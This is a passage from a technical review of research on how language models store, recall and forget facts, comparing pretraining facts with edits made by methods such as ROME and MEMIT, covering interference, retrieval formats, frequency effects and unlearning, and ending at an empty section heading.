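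The forgetting analysis used codes for gene functions and other biological terms. The model had 43 of these right before training, and it got 24 of them wrong at least once during 20 training passes. Facts in the training data had a tenth of the others' risk of becoming wrong (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). Latent knowledge made no clear difference to this risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.86.

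With so few facts, the confidence interval for latent knowledge was wide (0.16 to 4.65), so latent knowledge could have provided a lot of protection or none. This measure may also differ little among facts that a model already answers correctly, because the right code would probably turn up at least once in 50 attempts. The benefit of continued exposure is much clearer. A fact known from pretraining can still be lost quickly if the model trains on similar facts and never sees that one again.

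Palit and colleagues found that in OLMo 2 1B, old facts made the partial recovery described earlier only when the new facts were about invented people. When the new facts were about real people, places or other things, the old facts kept declining even after the model had learned all the new ones. The researchers attribute this decline to a shift in the model's answers that training does not reverse because the shift still helps with the new facts.

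This seems to conflict with Wen and Zhang's finding that untouched facts survived training on 3,000 real statements in the same format, possibly because those statements covered many kinds of answer, which would make a shared shift smaller. The biological codes, by contrast, all have the same form and begin with the same letters. How well pretraining facts survive therefore depends partly on what the model learns next.

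### Is lateness the cause?

Wen and Zhang's results show that common ways of editing a model produce less durable facts than pretraining does. Late timing may not be why the edits fade, because the edited facts were also false and used one sentence pattern, and the edits changed only a few layers. Wen and Zhang did not test edits made with several wordings of the same fact.

The differences between editing methods are strong evidence against explaining the loss of edited facts by timing alone. In Llama3-8B, MALMEN and ROME both added false facts after pretraining, using the same prompts, but 81.5 percent of the MALMEN edits survived later training, compared with 37.4 percent of the ROME edits. Almost all edits to GPT-J also survived full fine-tuning. Since false facts added late can last, much of ROME's weakness must come from how it changes the model.

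Whether an edited fact is true may still affect how long it lasts. A model that has learned that Microsoft made Windows Mobile has also learned many related facts, and these may weaken an edit that changes the answer to "Apple", even when the later training text mentions neither company. One test that would take little compute is to use ROME to teach GPT-2 XL true facts that it gets wrong. If those facts lasted much longer than false ones, conflict with existing knowledge would be part of the reason false edits fade. Researchers could then repeat the edits with several wordings, or spread them over more layers, while keeping everything else the same.

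A fair comparison also has to use the same facts in both groups. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently*, offer a useful example from a different field. They tested whether audio-language models forget a fact about a piece of music more easily when they access it through a written description or through the recording. They required the same answer and the same later training in both conditions, with no clues that made one condition easier. They also recorded how strongly the model learned each fact, so that a larger loss wouldn't simply reflect a larger initial gain.

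Liu and colleagues found that the models forgot more when tested with the written descriptions, even after accounting for differences in the initial gain. This result doesn't compare early and late facts, but it shows that the same answer can be more or less durable depending on how a model reaches it. Wen and Zhang's experiment put both groups of facts through the same later training, but the groups contained different facts. It also matched the facts' strength only before the edit, and the edited answers were far more probable afterward.

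To isolate the effect of timing, researchers could teach the same invented facts to two checkpoints of one model, one from the middle of pretraining and one from the end. They would use the same documents, number and spacing of exposures, batch size and learning rate for both, and update all the weights. Both models would then train on the same unrelated text. Keeping this later text the same is important because O'Neill and colleagues found that the wording of later facts can matter more than the wording of the fact being tested.

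Any difference in retention would then come from how much training the model had already had. Some of the facts taught at the middle checkpoint could also go through the rest of pretraining before the test, to show whether that training makes facts more durable or simply removes the weak ones. The experiment would need more facts than earlier experiments have used. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 400 facts in each group if retention were near 50 percent.

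The closest existing evidence on timing comes from two studies. Chang and colleagues saw somewhat faster forgetting at their last checkpoint when the learning rate was fixed, and Feng and colleagues found a benefit from early exposure for whole subjects. Timing may therefore have some effect, but neither result suggests that it could explain most of the gap between ROME's edits and pretraining facts.

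## Where late-learned facts and pretraining facts are stored

Edits may be fragile because they occupy less of the network than pretraining facts do. To test this explanation, researchers need to know where each kind of fact is stored. They choose where to make an edit, but they have to infer where a pretraining fact is, mostly by studying how the model retrieves it.

### How a model recalls a pretraining fact

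Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one vector, at one token position and layer, to its value from the first run. The importance of that vector is:

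indirect effect = P(answer with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention contributions. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads its name, and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

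In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall by switching off parts of GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They found that recall begins with enrichment, in which the early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. When they converted this vector into token probabilities, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the later layers were associated with the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position cut the share of related tokens by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

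The last position of the prompt then takes in the relation, such as "is owned by", and uses it to extract one attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking attention to the subject in somewhat later layers lowered it by up to 60 percent.

This extraction involves more than copying, because before it the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector favored. For 68.2 percent of the prompts, at least one attention layer then added a vector whose top token was the final answer, compared with 31.3 percent for the feed-forward layers. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, and these links were spread over 150 heads. A pretraining fact can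 therefore depend on attention weights in the upper layers as well as feed-forward weights in the lower ones.

A change at the extraction step can stop a model from stating a fact without altering the earlier layers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave the open model Pythia-1.4B prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. When they reversed and slightly weakened the output of a single attention head, the model gave the false capital 88 percent of the time and the real one 4 percent. The intervention worked less well on other kinds of facts.

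### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best at the layer where tracing locates it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at several layers, and measured how close each edit came to making the new answer certain.

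At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, editing success was slightly negatively correlated with the tracing effect (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 still changed the answers.

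The correlation may be weak partly because almost every edit worked. Average scores were above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship when they used other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing did help predict success when they changed the task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

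The result makes sense if an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal from layer 6 can outweigh what other layers contribute. A successful ROME edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact, and parts of that fact may remain elsewhere.

### Grafting fine-tuned weights into the original model

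Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so the location of a fine-tuned fact is also uncertain. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) look for it by combining the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning.

The combined model reads a prompt one token at a time, and at each token the researchers choose which components use the fine-tuned weights and which use the original ones. The model stores the results so that later tokens can attend to them, even when those tokens use a different combination of weights. For example, the fine-tuned weights might process only "Brad Pitt" in "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", while the original weights process the rest. If the combined model then gives the new co-star, using the fine-tuned weights on the name alone was enough to produce that answer.

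Causal tracing replaces a vector along with everything earlier layers added to it, so it cannot easily distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it along. Grafting leaves the incoming vector in place and changes only the computation that follows.

Nief and colleagues made three datasets, each with 1,000 invented film relations, and trained Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL on them for ten passes. One dataset put real actors in invented films, another used invented actors and films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. Each relation appeared in ten templates, half of them short articles and half single sentences or questions with answers.

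In the main test, the model had to name an actor's co-star. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. The results for invented films with real actors were as follows:

| Positions using fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name only | Partial in some models, strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last position only | 53% in Gemma, similar in Llama, much lower in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
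| Both | Nearly that of the full fine-tuned model |
| Every position except these two | Near zero, like the original model |

The first route resembles the enrichment that Geva and colleagues found for pretraining facts. The second route, which Nief and colleagues call recall, retrieves the co-star at the last position even though the original weights processed the actor's name without adding anything about the new film. GPT-2 XL also performed fairly well when every position except the last used fine-tuned weights, so positions between the name and the end of the prompt may also be able to retrieve the fact.

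To find the components responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A starred with B" to fail when asked about B. They trained one model on the actors in a single order and another on both orders, so the first learned this type of sentence but not the reversed pairs in the test. In Gemma and Llama, they supplied most of the missing knowledge by grafting two sets of weights from the second model into the first at the last token position: the attention output matrices, which write what attention has gathered into the residual stream, and the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.

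Late feed-forward layers therefore mattered more in Nief and colleagues' experiments than in Geva and colleagues' account. The difference may come from the methods rather than from when the models learned the facts, because Geva and colleagues switched components off, whereas Nief and colleagues replaced one working component with another. How much each route mattered also depended on the training. With a tenth of the learning rate, no weight decay and some general text mixed in, the two routes still worked together, but each was weaker alone. The same was true when Gemma was trained on reworded Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films.

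### Are pretraining facts spread more widely?

Nief and colleagues did not test pretraining facts, and a matched comparison would be hard to make. Grafting requires a copy of the model from before it learned the fact. For a pretraining fact, that copy is an earlier checkpoint, which also lacks all the later general training, so swapping weights between the two would change far more than the fact.

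A better comparison would use two pretraining runs that start from the same point and differ only in whether their data includes the facts. The OLMo 2 midtraining run and the rerun with added documents, discussed earlier, come close. The documents inserted 32 times might have left traces strong enough for a recall test.

The indirect evidence suggests that learning a fact late doesn't by itself confine it to one place in the model. The models used two positions in the prompt and several layers for the film relations, which they had learned in a short burst of fine-tuning.

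The layer-freezing experiments do not settle whether pretraining facts are spread more widely than edits. In these experiments, pretraining facts lasted about equally well whichever layers later training changed. This could be because each fact is spread over many layers, or because each depends on only a few layers, which differ from fact to fact. In the second case, training any one block of layers would damage some facts and spare others, leaving the average about the same. This explanation is plausible because Hase and colleagues found that different facts trace to different layers. Measuring how each pretraining fact responds to changes in different blocks would help separate the two explanations.

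Wording can also change where a model retrieves a fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, a classifier could identify a person's employer from the vector at the name only if the model had seen varied biographies. The model learned the facts during pretraining in both cases, so timing did not cause the difference. The ten templates in the grafting experiment may have encouraged the models to attach the new relations to the actors' names. Fine-tuning on one repeated sentence might produce a different pattern.

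### How new facts disturb old ones

A simplified feed-forward layer shows why new facts disturb old ones with similar internal representations. Suppose that a matrix W retrieves a value v when multiplied by a key k. To learn a new pair, training changes the matrix in proportion to its error:

change in W = η (v_new − W k_new) k_newᵀ

Here η is the learning rate. Multiplying this change by an old key gives the effect on an old fact:

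change in old answer = η (k_new · k_old) (v_new − W k_new)

The old answer stays the same if the two keys have no overlap or if the matrix already gives the right new answer. Otherwise, the damage grows with both the overlap and the error.

Zucchet and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they fine-tuned a small transformer on biographies of new people. Recall of people from pretraining collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Fine-tuning on some of the people the model had already learned, for whom the error would be small, caused no comparable loss.

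The error for new people was large partly because the model gave confident wrong answers about them. In pretraining, it began doing this at the same time as it began recalling individual facts. If the model has to choose a person's employer from the 500 companies in the dataset and gives each a probability of 0.002, training pushes each wrong company's score down only slightly. If it gives one wrong company a probability of 0.9, training initially pushes that company's score down 450 times as hard. This can also lower the company's score for people the model learned about earlier who have similar keys and do work there.

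Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns, which record how strongly each position attends to the others, remained stable during fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning had not disrupted the attention needed to find a person's name. They also reproduced the main results in a network with one hidden layer and no attention, so interference in feed-forward layers is enough to cause such a collapse.

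Other attention weights in the transformer could still have been damaged. Stable attention patterns show that the model still attends to the same positions, but the output matrices could have changed how it uses the information there. Those matrices were important for recalling the film relations, so they could matter for forgetting too.

When the researchers mixed biographies of the original people into fine-tuning, a method called replay, the model lost less old knowledge by the end, but the initial drop still occurred. This is as the equation would lead us to expect, because replay leaves the overlap between old and new keys in place but gives training repeated chances to correct the old answers. In separate runs that switched regularly between groups of people, the model learned new people more easily as training went on.

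These experiments are a severe test because the new biographies were of the same type as the old ones, with the same six attributes. Chang and colleagues found slower forgetting when they inserted invented passages into ordinary pretraining text. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that forgetting was worse in their study because the training data changed more abruptly.

### Stored but out of reach

A model can also store a fact firmly but fail to retrieve it when asked a particular question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated storage from retrieval by training two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages. In the first stage, one copy learned 1,000 invented capitals from plain statements, while the other learned the same capitals from statements and four other formats, such as questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000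 new capitals from identical plain statements.

Accuracy on the new capitals was as follows:

| Prompt | First stage used statements only | First stage used five formats |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models recalled the new facts about equally well when tested in the format they had seen. Only one could also retrieve the facts from a list entry, because it had practiced earlier with other formats, though neither model had trained on that exact one. The statement-only model's accuracy on list entries stayed at zero even when it trained on the new facts four times as long.

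The practice helped even when its content was wrong or about something else. Accuracy on list entries was 63.9 percent when the first stage used incorrect capitals and 90 percent when it used currencies. The model had learned a way of retrieving facts that also worked for those it had not yet seen.

Jang and colleagues traced this to the vector at the last position, just before the answer. In the statement-only model, replacing that vector in a list prompt with the one from a plain statement raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on statements from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. A vector taken from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so the vector was not simply supplying the answer.

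The researchers could also change how the model would later retrieve a fact without rewriting the training text. During the second stage, they shifted the vector toward the one that another format produced, then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent when they left the vector unshifted during that stage and 10 percent when they shifted it randomly.

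When recalling a pretraining fact, a model can draw on the many ways it has learned to answer questions about similar facts. It may not be able to do this for a fact learned from one sentence, even if it stores that fact just as firmly. The size of this disadvantage depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, could already answer 60.3 percent of the list prompts after learning only from statements.

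Jang and colleagues did not test whether the facts survived later training, but their method could show whether forgetting is sometimes a failure of retrieval. After a model stops giving a fact, researchers could restore the vector that used to precede the answer. If the model then gave the fact again, at least some of the stored association would have survived.

### Facts that support further learning

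Pretraining facts that a model recalls equally well can still differ in how useful they are for learning something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) based new relations on 70 existing ones. For example, they assigned each continent an animal, taught the model that the emblem of Paris in a fictional book shows a crab, and then asked about Munich's emblem, without ever saying that the animals stood for continents.

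Before this training, the researchers tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, could identify the continent from the model's vector at the end of each place name. Across the relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with how well the model later handled new cases, at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers accounted for how well the model recalled the original relation, how often the subjects appeared in a large pretraining corpus, and how many subjects and answers the relation had.

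The model's recall of the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Also, when a model gave the wrong animal, the continent corresponding to that animal was more often among the probe's top predictions than among the original model's. These results suggest that fine-tuning builds on the information available at the subject's name.

This may help explain why some late-learned facts are hard to use. A model that retrieves a new fact only at the last position could state it correctly without having it available when it processes the subject. Mehri and Schütze did not test this directly, because they studied relations that the models had already learned in pretraining. One could test it by teaching models the same invented relations through either repeated or varied text, then building new relations on them in each case.

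### A trace of when the model learned something

A model's activations can also reveal how recently it learned about a subject. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in sequence. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases so that the model could not use what it knew from pretraining. When they averaged the activations for each set, the six averages fell along a line in the order the model had learned the sets.

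A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from those in the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, including people it had not seen in training. The researchers found the same pattern with LoRA. The probe still worked after they balanced the groups for the model's confidence and loss, so confidence alone does not explain the pattern.

The signal reflects the amount of training as well as its recency. Training on an old set again moved it to the most recent end of the line, but training on a set for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction. After another 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe could still separate the first set from the last with about 63 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model had by then seen both sets equally recently, so facts that receive the same later training can still differ according to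 when the model first learned them.

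## Whether frequently seen facts are harder to overwrite

Pretraining facts usually appear in a model's training data far more often than facts added later, which could explain why some original answers are hard to replace. Several studies find that well-known facts are harder to change, but they define "well-known" in different ways, and some test methods that don't change the model's weights.

### Four measures of how established a fact is

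That Warsaw is the capital of Poland is a well-established fact by any standard, but researchers could measure this in at least four ways:

| Measure | For Poland and Warsaw | Why it might predict resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Entity popularity | How often text mentions Poland, or how many people read its Wikipedia page | The model knows many related facts that support the answer |
| Co-occurrence | How many passages mention both Poland and Warsaw | Each passage may strengthen the link between the names |
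| Statement frequency | How many passages say that Warsaw is the capital | Each passage is an exposure to the fact itself |
| Confidence | The probability the model gives "Warsaw" when asked | A new answer has to overtake it |

Entity popularity, how often two names appear together, and model confidence can give very different estimates of how often a model saw the same fact. A popular entity can have obscure facts, and a passage can mention both names without stating the fact that connects them. Confidence depends on the model's size and later training as well as on its data.

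Measures of entity popularity agree only loosely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared three of them for 35,868 entities: links from other facts in a database, mentions in Wikipedia, and page views. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. A fourth measure, statement frequency, counts how often a text states the fact itself. It is the closest of the four to a count of exposures, but it is hard to obtain for real text because writers can state a fact in so many ways. Most studies use one of the other three.

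### The gap a new answer has to close

To become the model's preferred answer, a replacement has to close this gap:

gap = log P(original answer) − log P(new answer)

The following invented cases show how the two probabilities affect it, using natural logarithms:

| Original answer | New answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.0001 | 7.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

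Raising the original answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.95 adds only 1.6 to the gap in log-probability between the two answers, whereas lowering the new answer's from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6. Confidence in the original answer can widen the gap only so far, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the gap grows without limit as the new answer's probability approaches zero.

Training also pushes the original answer down harder when the model is more confident in it, because the push is proportional to the answer's probability, as in the earlier example of the 500 companies. Counting only the direct effect on the two answers' scores, the gap between them initially shrinks about 1.6 times as fast when the original answer has a probability of 0.95 as when it has 0.20. If frequent facts are much harder to overwrite, the model's greater confidence in them probably isn't the only reason.

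Editing methods usually do far more than close the gap between the old answer and the new one. In Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example, "Apple" trailed "Microsoft" by at least 0.9 before the edit and led it by at least 6.9 afterward. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact was easy to overwrite.

### Changing the answer in the prompt

Gottesman and colleagues had unusually good frequency data because they pretrained their models on Wikipedia text in which they had tracked every entity. They tested whether a false statement in the prompt would change a model's answer. For example, they gave it "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted "Rome" as a success. The experiment did not alter the model's weights, so it shows how easily a prompt can override a fact, not how hard the fact is to overwrite.

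The researchers used a model with 1 billion weights that had made six passes through the data, and tested it at checkpoints 100,000 steps apart. They counted a pair of names as rare if the two appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps, and common if they did so in 100 or more. They classified both the subject's pairing with the original answer (France and Paris) and with the replacement (France and Rome).

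At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, the replacement succeeded in 58 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the group. After about one pass through the data, common facts had become much harder to replace. The success rate for rare facts fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training, and fell again at the end. The frequency of the original pair mattered most, but replacements also succeeded more often if they had rarely appeared with the subject.

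Part of this difference may come from facts the model hadn't learned or had forgotten. The test included every question that at least one checkpoint had answered correctly, so any given checkpoint may have lacked the fact. That is more likely for rare facts, and a model that hasn't learned a country's capital has no learned answer to overwrite. Consistent with this explanation, the final model changed its answer more readily on questions where it had switched between right and wrong during training. Comparing only facts that the model had learned equally well at each checkpoint would show whether frequency has an effect of its own.

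Yu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern for capitals. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, then counted how often the names appeared in the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models. The model gave the real capital despite the false one in the prompt more often when the country appeared more often in the data, and also when the country and its real capital appeared together in more documents.

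The models were also less likely to learn a replacement if it was a common name. They learned Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. This can be consistent with the gap calculation, because a name can be common in general and still be an unlikely answer to a particular question. Beijing may be harder to teach as the capital of Poland because the model already associates it strongly with China.

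A larger replication gave more mixed results. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran the capitals test on 31 models. In 17 of them, preference for the real capital correlated with the country's frequency at 0.3 or higher and was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. The relationship disappeared in the 14-billion and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.

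Qwen3 reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that with so much data, the model may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well enough that frequency no longer mattered. That would fit the idea of a learnability threshold, since few countries would still fall near it. But the researchers estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

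In their other tests, resistance changed while pretraining frequency stayed the same. Post-training lowered Qwen3's preference for its memorized answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points across six kinds of fact, while one form of post-training raised Ministral-3's by 20.9. Changing the wording of the question shifted the preference by up to 95 points in one model, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80. A result from one question format could therefore depend more on the format than on the fact.

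### Changing the weights

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* is an early study of how a fact's popularity relates to editing it in a model's weights. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact and grouped the facts by three measures of popularity: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in the Wikidata database, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the answer. They call the last measure co-occurrence, but it counts connections in a database, not appearances in text.

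Higher popularity went with lower success on all three measures. The decline was slight when the researchers used the prompt from the edit. It was much larger with reworded prompts, where success on the most popular facts fell below the average by roughly these amounts:

| Measure | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 14 points | 11 points |
| Number of links | 21 points | 13 points |
| Paths between subject and answer | 9 points | 7 points |

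Edits to popular facts could still replace the answer to the original prompt, but they changed the answer for fewer other phrasings of the question. This may be because pretraining gives a model more ways to retrieve a popular fact, so an edit made through one of them would leave more of the others intact.

Ma and colleagues also found that the standard editing tests contain many facts that models barely know. Before the edit, the original answer was no more likely than its replacement in 16 percent of CounterFact cases and 43 percent of zsRE cases. Even when given examples, Llama-2-7B-chat produced the original answer for only 57 percent of the CounterFact cases. Many of the edits to less popular facts therefore didn't overwrite anything, which would make overwriting look easier than it is.

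A model's confidence in its original answer appears to matter less to an edit's success than the new answer's starting probability. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of three models, using single-layer fine-tuning, LoRA, ROME and MEMIT. In all twelve combinations of model and method, new answers that were less likely before the edit tended to be less likely after it, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.64. In preliminary tests, the original answer's probability was not significantly related to success.

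That is roughly what the gap calculation would predict, but it isn't clear evidence of resistance to overwriting. If an edit raised every new answer's log-probability by the same amount, the answers that started lowest would also finish lowest, and the correlation would be perfect. Measuring how much training each edit needs to reach a fixed probability would be more informative.

Ge and colleagues also found that abstract edits, such as making the cat a kind of plant, were generally less effective than specific ones, such as making the British Shorthair a kind of dog. The models assigned the abstract claims lower probability even before editing. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that SDF works poorly on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Because abstract facts may also be common ones, an effect of abstraction could look like an effect of frequency in a study that mixes fact types.

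The strongest evidence that frequency itself matters comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop giving an answer without necessarily teaching it another. For *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, giving one group of people ten times as many biographies as another. Despite this difference in exposure, by the end of training the models answered questions about both groups with about 80 percent accuracy.

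The researchers then trained the models to make the correct answers to these questions less likely. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20 percent for both groups. But when the researchers asked the model to complete a biography, it still gave the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequently seen people. The pattern held in larger models and with a second unlearning method. A third method, which taught the models to answer "I don't know", barely affected their ability to complete biographies for either group.

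More exposure didn't protect the answers to the questions used in unlearning, but it did protect the same facts in another format. This resembles what Ma and colleagues found with edits. However, the frequently seen people also had biographies with more varied wording. Giving both groups the same variety would separate the effect of frequency from that of variety.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B. They counted how often each subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data, then tried to remove either frequent or rare facts. The median count in the frequent group was at least 100 times that in the rare group. For the same loss in the model's general performance, frequent facts were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact, it still rated that answer as true almost as strongly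 as before. One test used only capital cities, so a difference in fact type can't explain its result. But the frequent facts were probably also the ones the model had learned best, and the researchers did not control which answer replaced the original.

### Hard to change or costly to change

An edit can be easy to make and still damage many other facts. The amount of training needed to replace an answer measures its resistance to overwriting, but several studies of popularity measure only how many other answers become wrong.

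Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, trained small models on two invented networks of facts about 200 entities. In one network, the entities had similar numbers of connections, while in the other a few entities had many, as in real data. They used the editing method ROME to replace one answer at a time with a marker meaning "deleted", then measured accuracy on every fact in the network.

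In the network with hubs, the number of connections an entity had correlated with the damage from deleting one of its facts at 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the model's depth, compared with 0.21 to 0.30 in the even network. The largest loss was 1.13 percentage points and the average was below 0.1, although Takahashi and colleagues call the damage catastrophic.

The total damage can also rise with popularity simply because popular entities have more connected facts to lose. If deleting one fact about an entity broke a tenth of its other facts, an entity with 100 other facts would lose ten and an entity with ten would lose one, even though every fact was equally vulnerable. Dividing the losses by the number of connected facts would show whether each fact about a popular entity is also more vulnerable.

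Zhang and colleagues built a network of 432,562 facts and used LoRA to teach four recent models false replacements for some of them. They then tested facts up to five links away from the replaced ones, using only those the model had previously answered correctly. Across the four models, 21 to 52 percent of these answers became wrong. The rate was consistently higher when many other facts in the network shared the same answer, which is how the researchers define popularity.

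This result is about collateral damage to neighboring facts. The paper also describes popular facts as easier to change directly, but its evidence again comes from neighboring facts, not from how often the updates themselves succeeded. Guessing could explain part of the pattern. A model that doesn't know where a company is based may say "United States" and be right. That fact would count as known and popular, but the model might easily guess differently after an update. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how popular the answer is, not how often text states the fact.

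The claim that changing a popular fact does more damage is less well supported. The effect was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisier in the other models. But in a separate experiment with the same model, updates to rare facts did more damage. On average, 85.1 percent of other facts became wrong after these updates, compared with 80.5 percent after updates to popular facts. Each figure comes from only ten updates, so the difference may be due to chance.

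Protecting popular facts during an update reduced damage more than protecting rare or randomly chosen ones. Training Qwen3.5-9B to also keep its original predictions on 100 unrelated prompts reduced the average damage from 79.8 percent to 74.7 percent when the prompts were random, 71.6 percent when they had rare answers, and 68.0 percent when they had popular answers.

Earlier results on the side effects of editing are also mixed. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits to popular entities did less harm to facts that should have stayed the same, but were much worse at changing facts that should have followed from the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, the model got the logical consequences of an edit right 53.8 percent of the time for randomly chosen entities and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

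### When both answers come from pretraining

A model can learn two versions of a fact during pretraining if the fact changes. For example, many older texts name one chief executive of a company, and newer ones name the successor. Because the model learns both names during pretraining, the differences between pretraining, fine-tuning and editing can't explain why it prefers one of them.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied 8,746 changes of heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches between 2010 and 2024. They asked four models, with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, who holds each position, and then who held it on a date after the change. They counted a case as a conflict if the model favored the older name when the question gave no date and the newer name when it did.

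A model might assign the newer name a higher probability than the older one in the dated question without having learned the newer fact, even if both names are unlikely. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which the newer name's tokens had an average log-probability of at least −3 when the date was included, equivalent to a typical probability of 5 percent per token. For example, a name whose two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −4 averages −2.5 and passes, even though the second token is below −3.

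The filter kept 28 percent of the cases for the smallest model and 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Among those that remained, the conflict rate ranged from 4.1 to 10.3 percent:

| Model | Conflicts after filtering |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% |

Passing the filter shows that the model has some knowledge of the newer answer and ranks it above the older one when given a date. The model may still not write the newer name unprompted, because a three-token name could pass with a total probability of about 0.01 percent.

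The preference for the older name seems to arise partly at the end of the prompt. When Hossain and colleagues copied the vector at the last position of the dated question into the undated one, the model switched names in 72 to 85 percent of cases at the most effective layer. This suggests that what the model retrieves depends on the question, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments with different formats.

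Hossain and colleagues hypothesize that the models prefer the older name because it appeared more often in their training data. This is plausible. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which would have left less time for text about the new officeholder to accumulate. But the researchers did not count how often either name appeared in the training data. The models also differ in their data, size and cutoff date, so the rising conflict rate in the table doesn't establish that larger models have more trouble with outdated facts.

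### How well frequency predicts resistance

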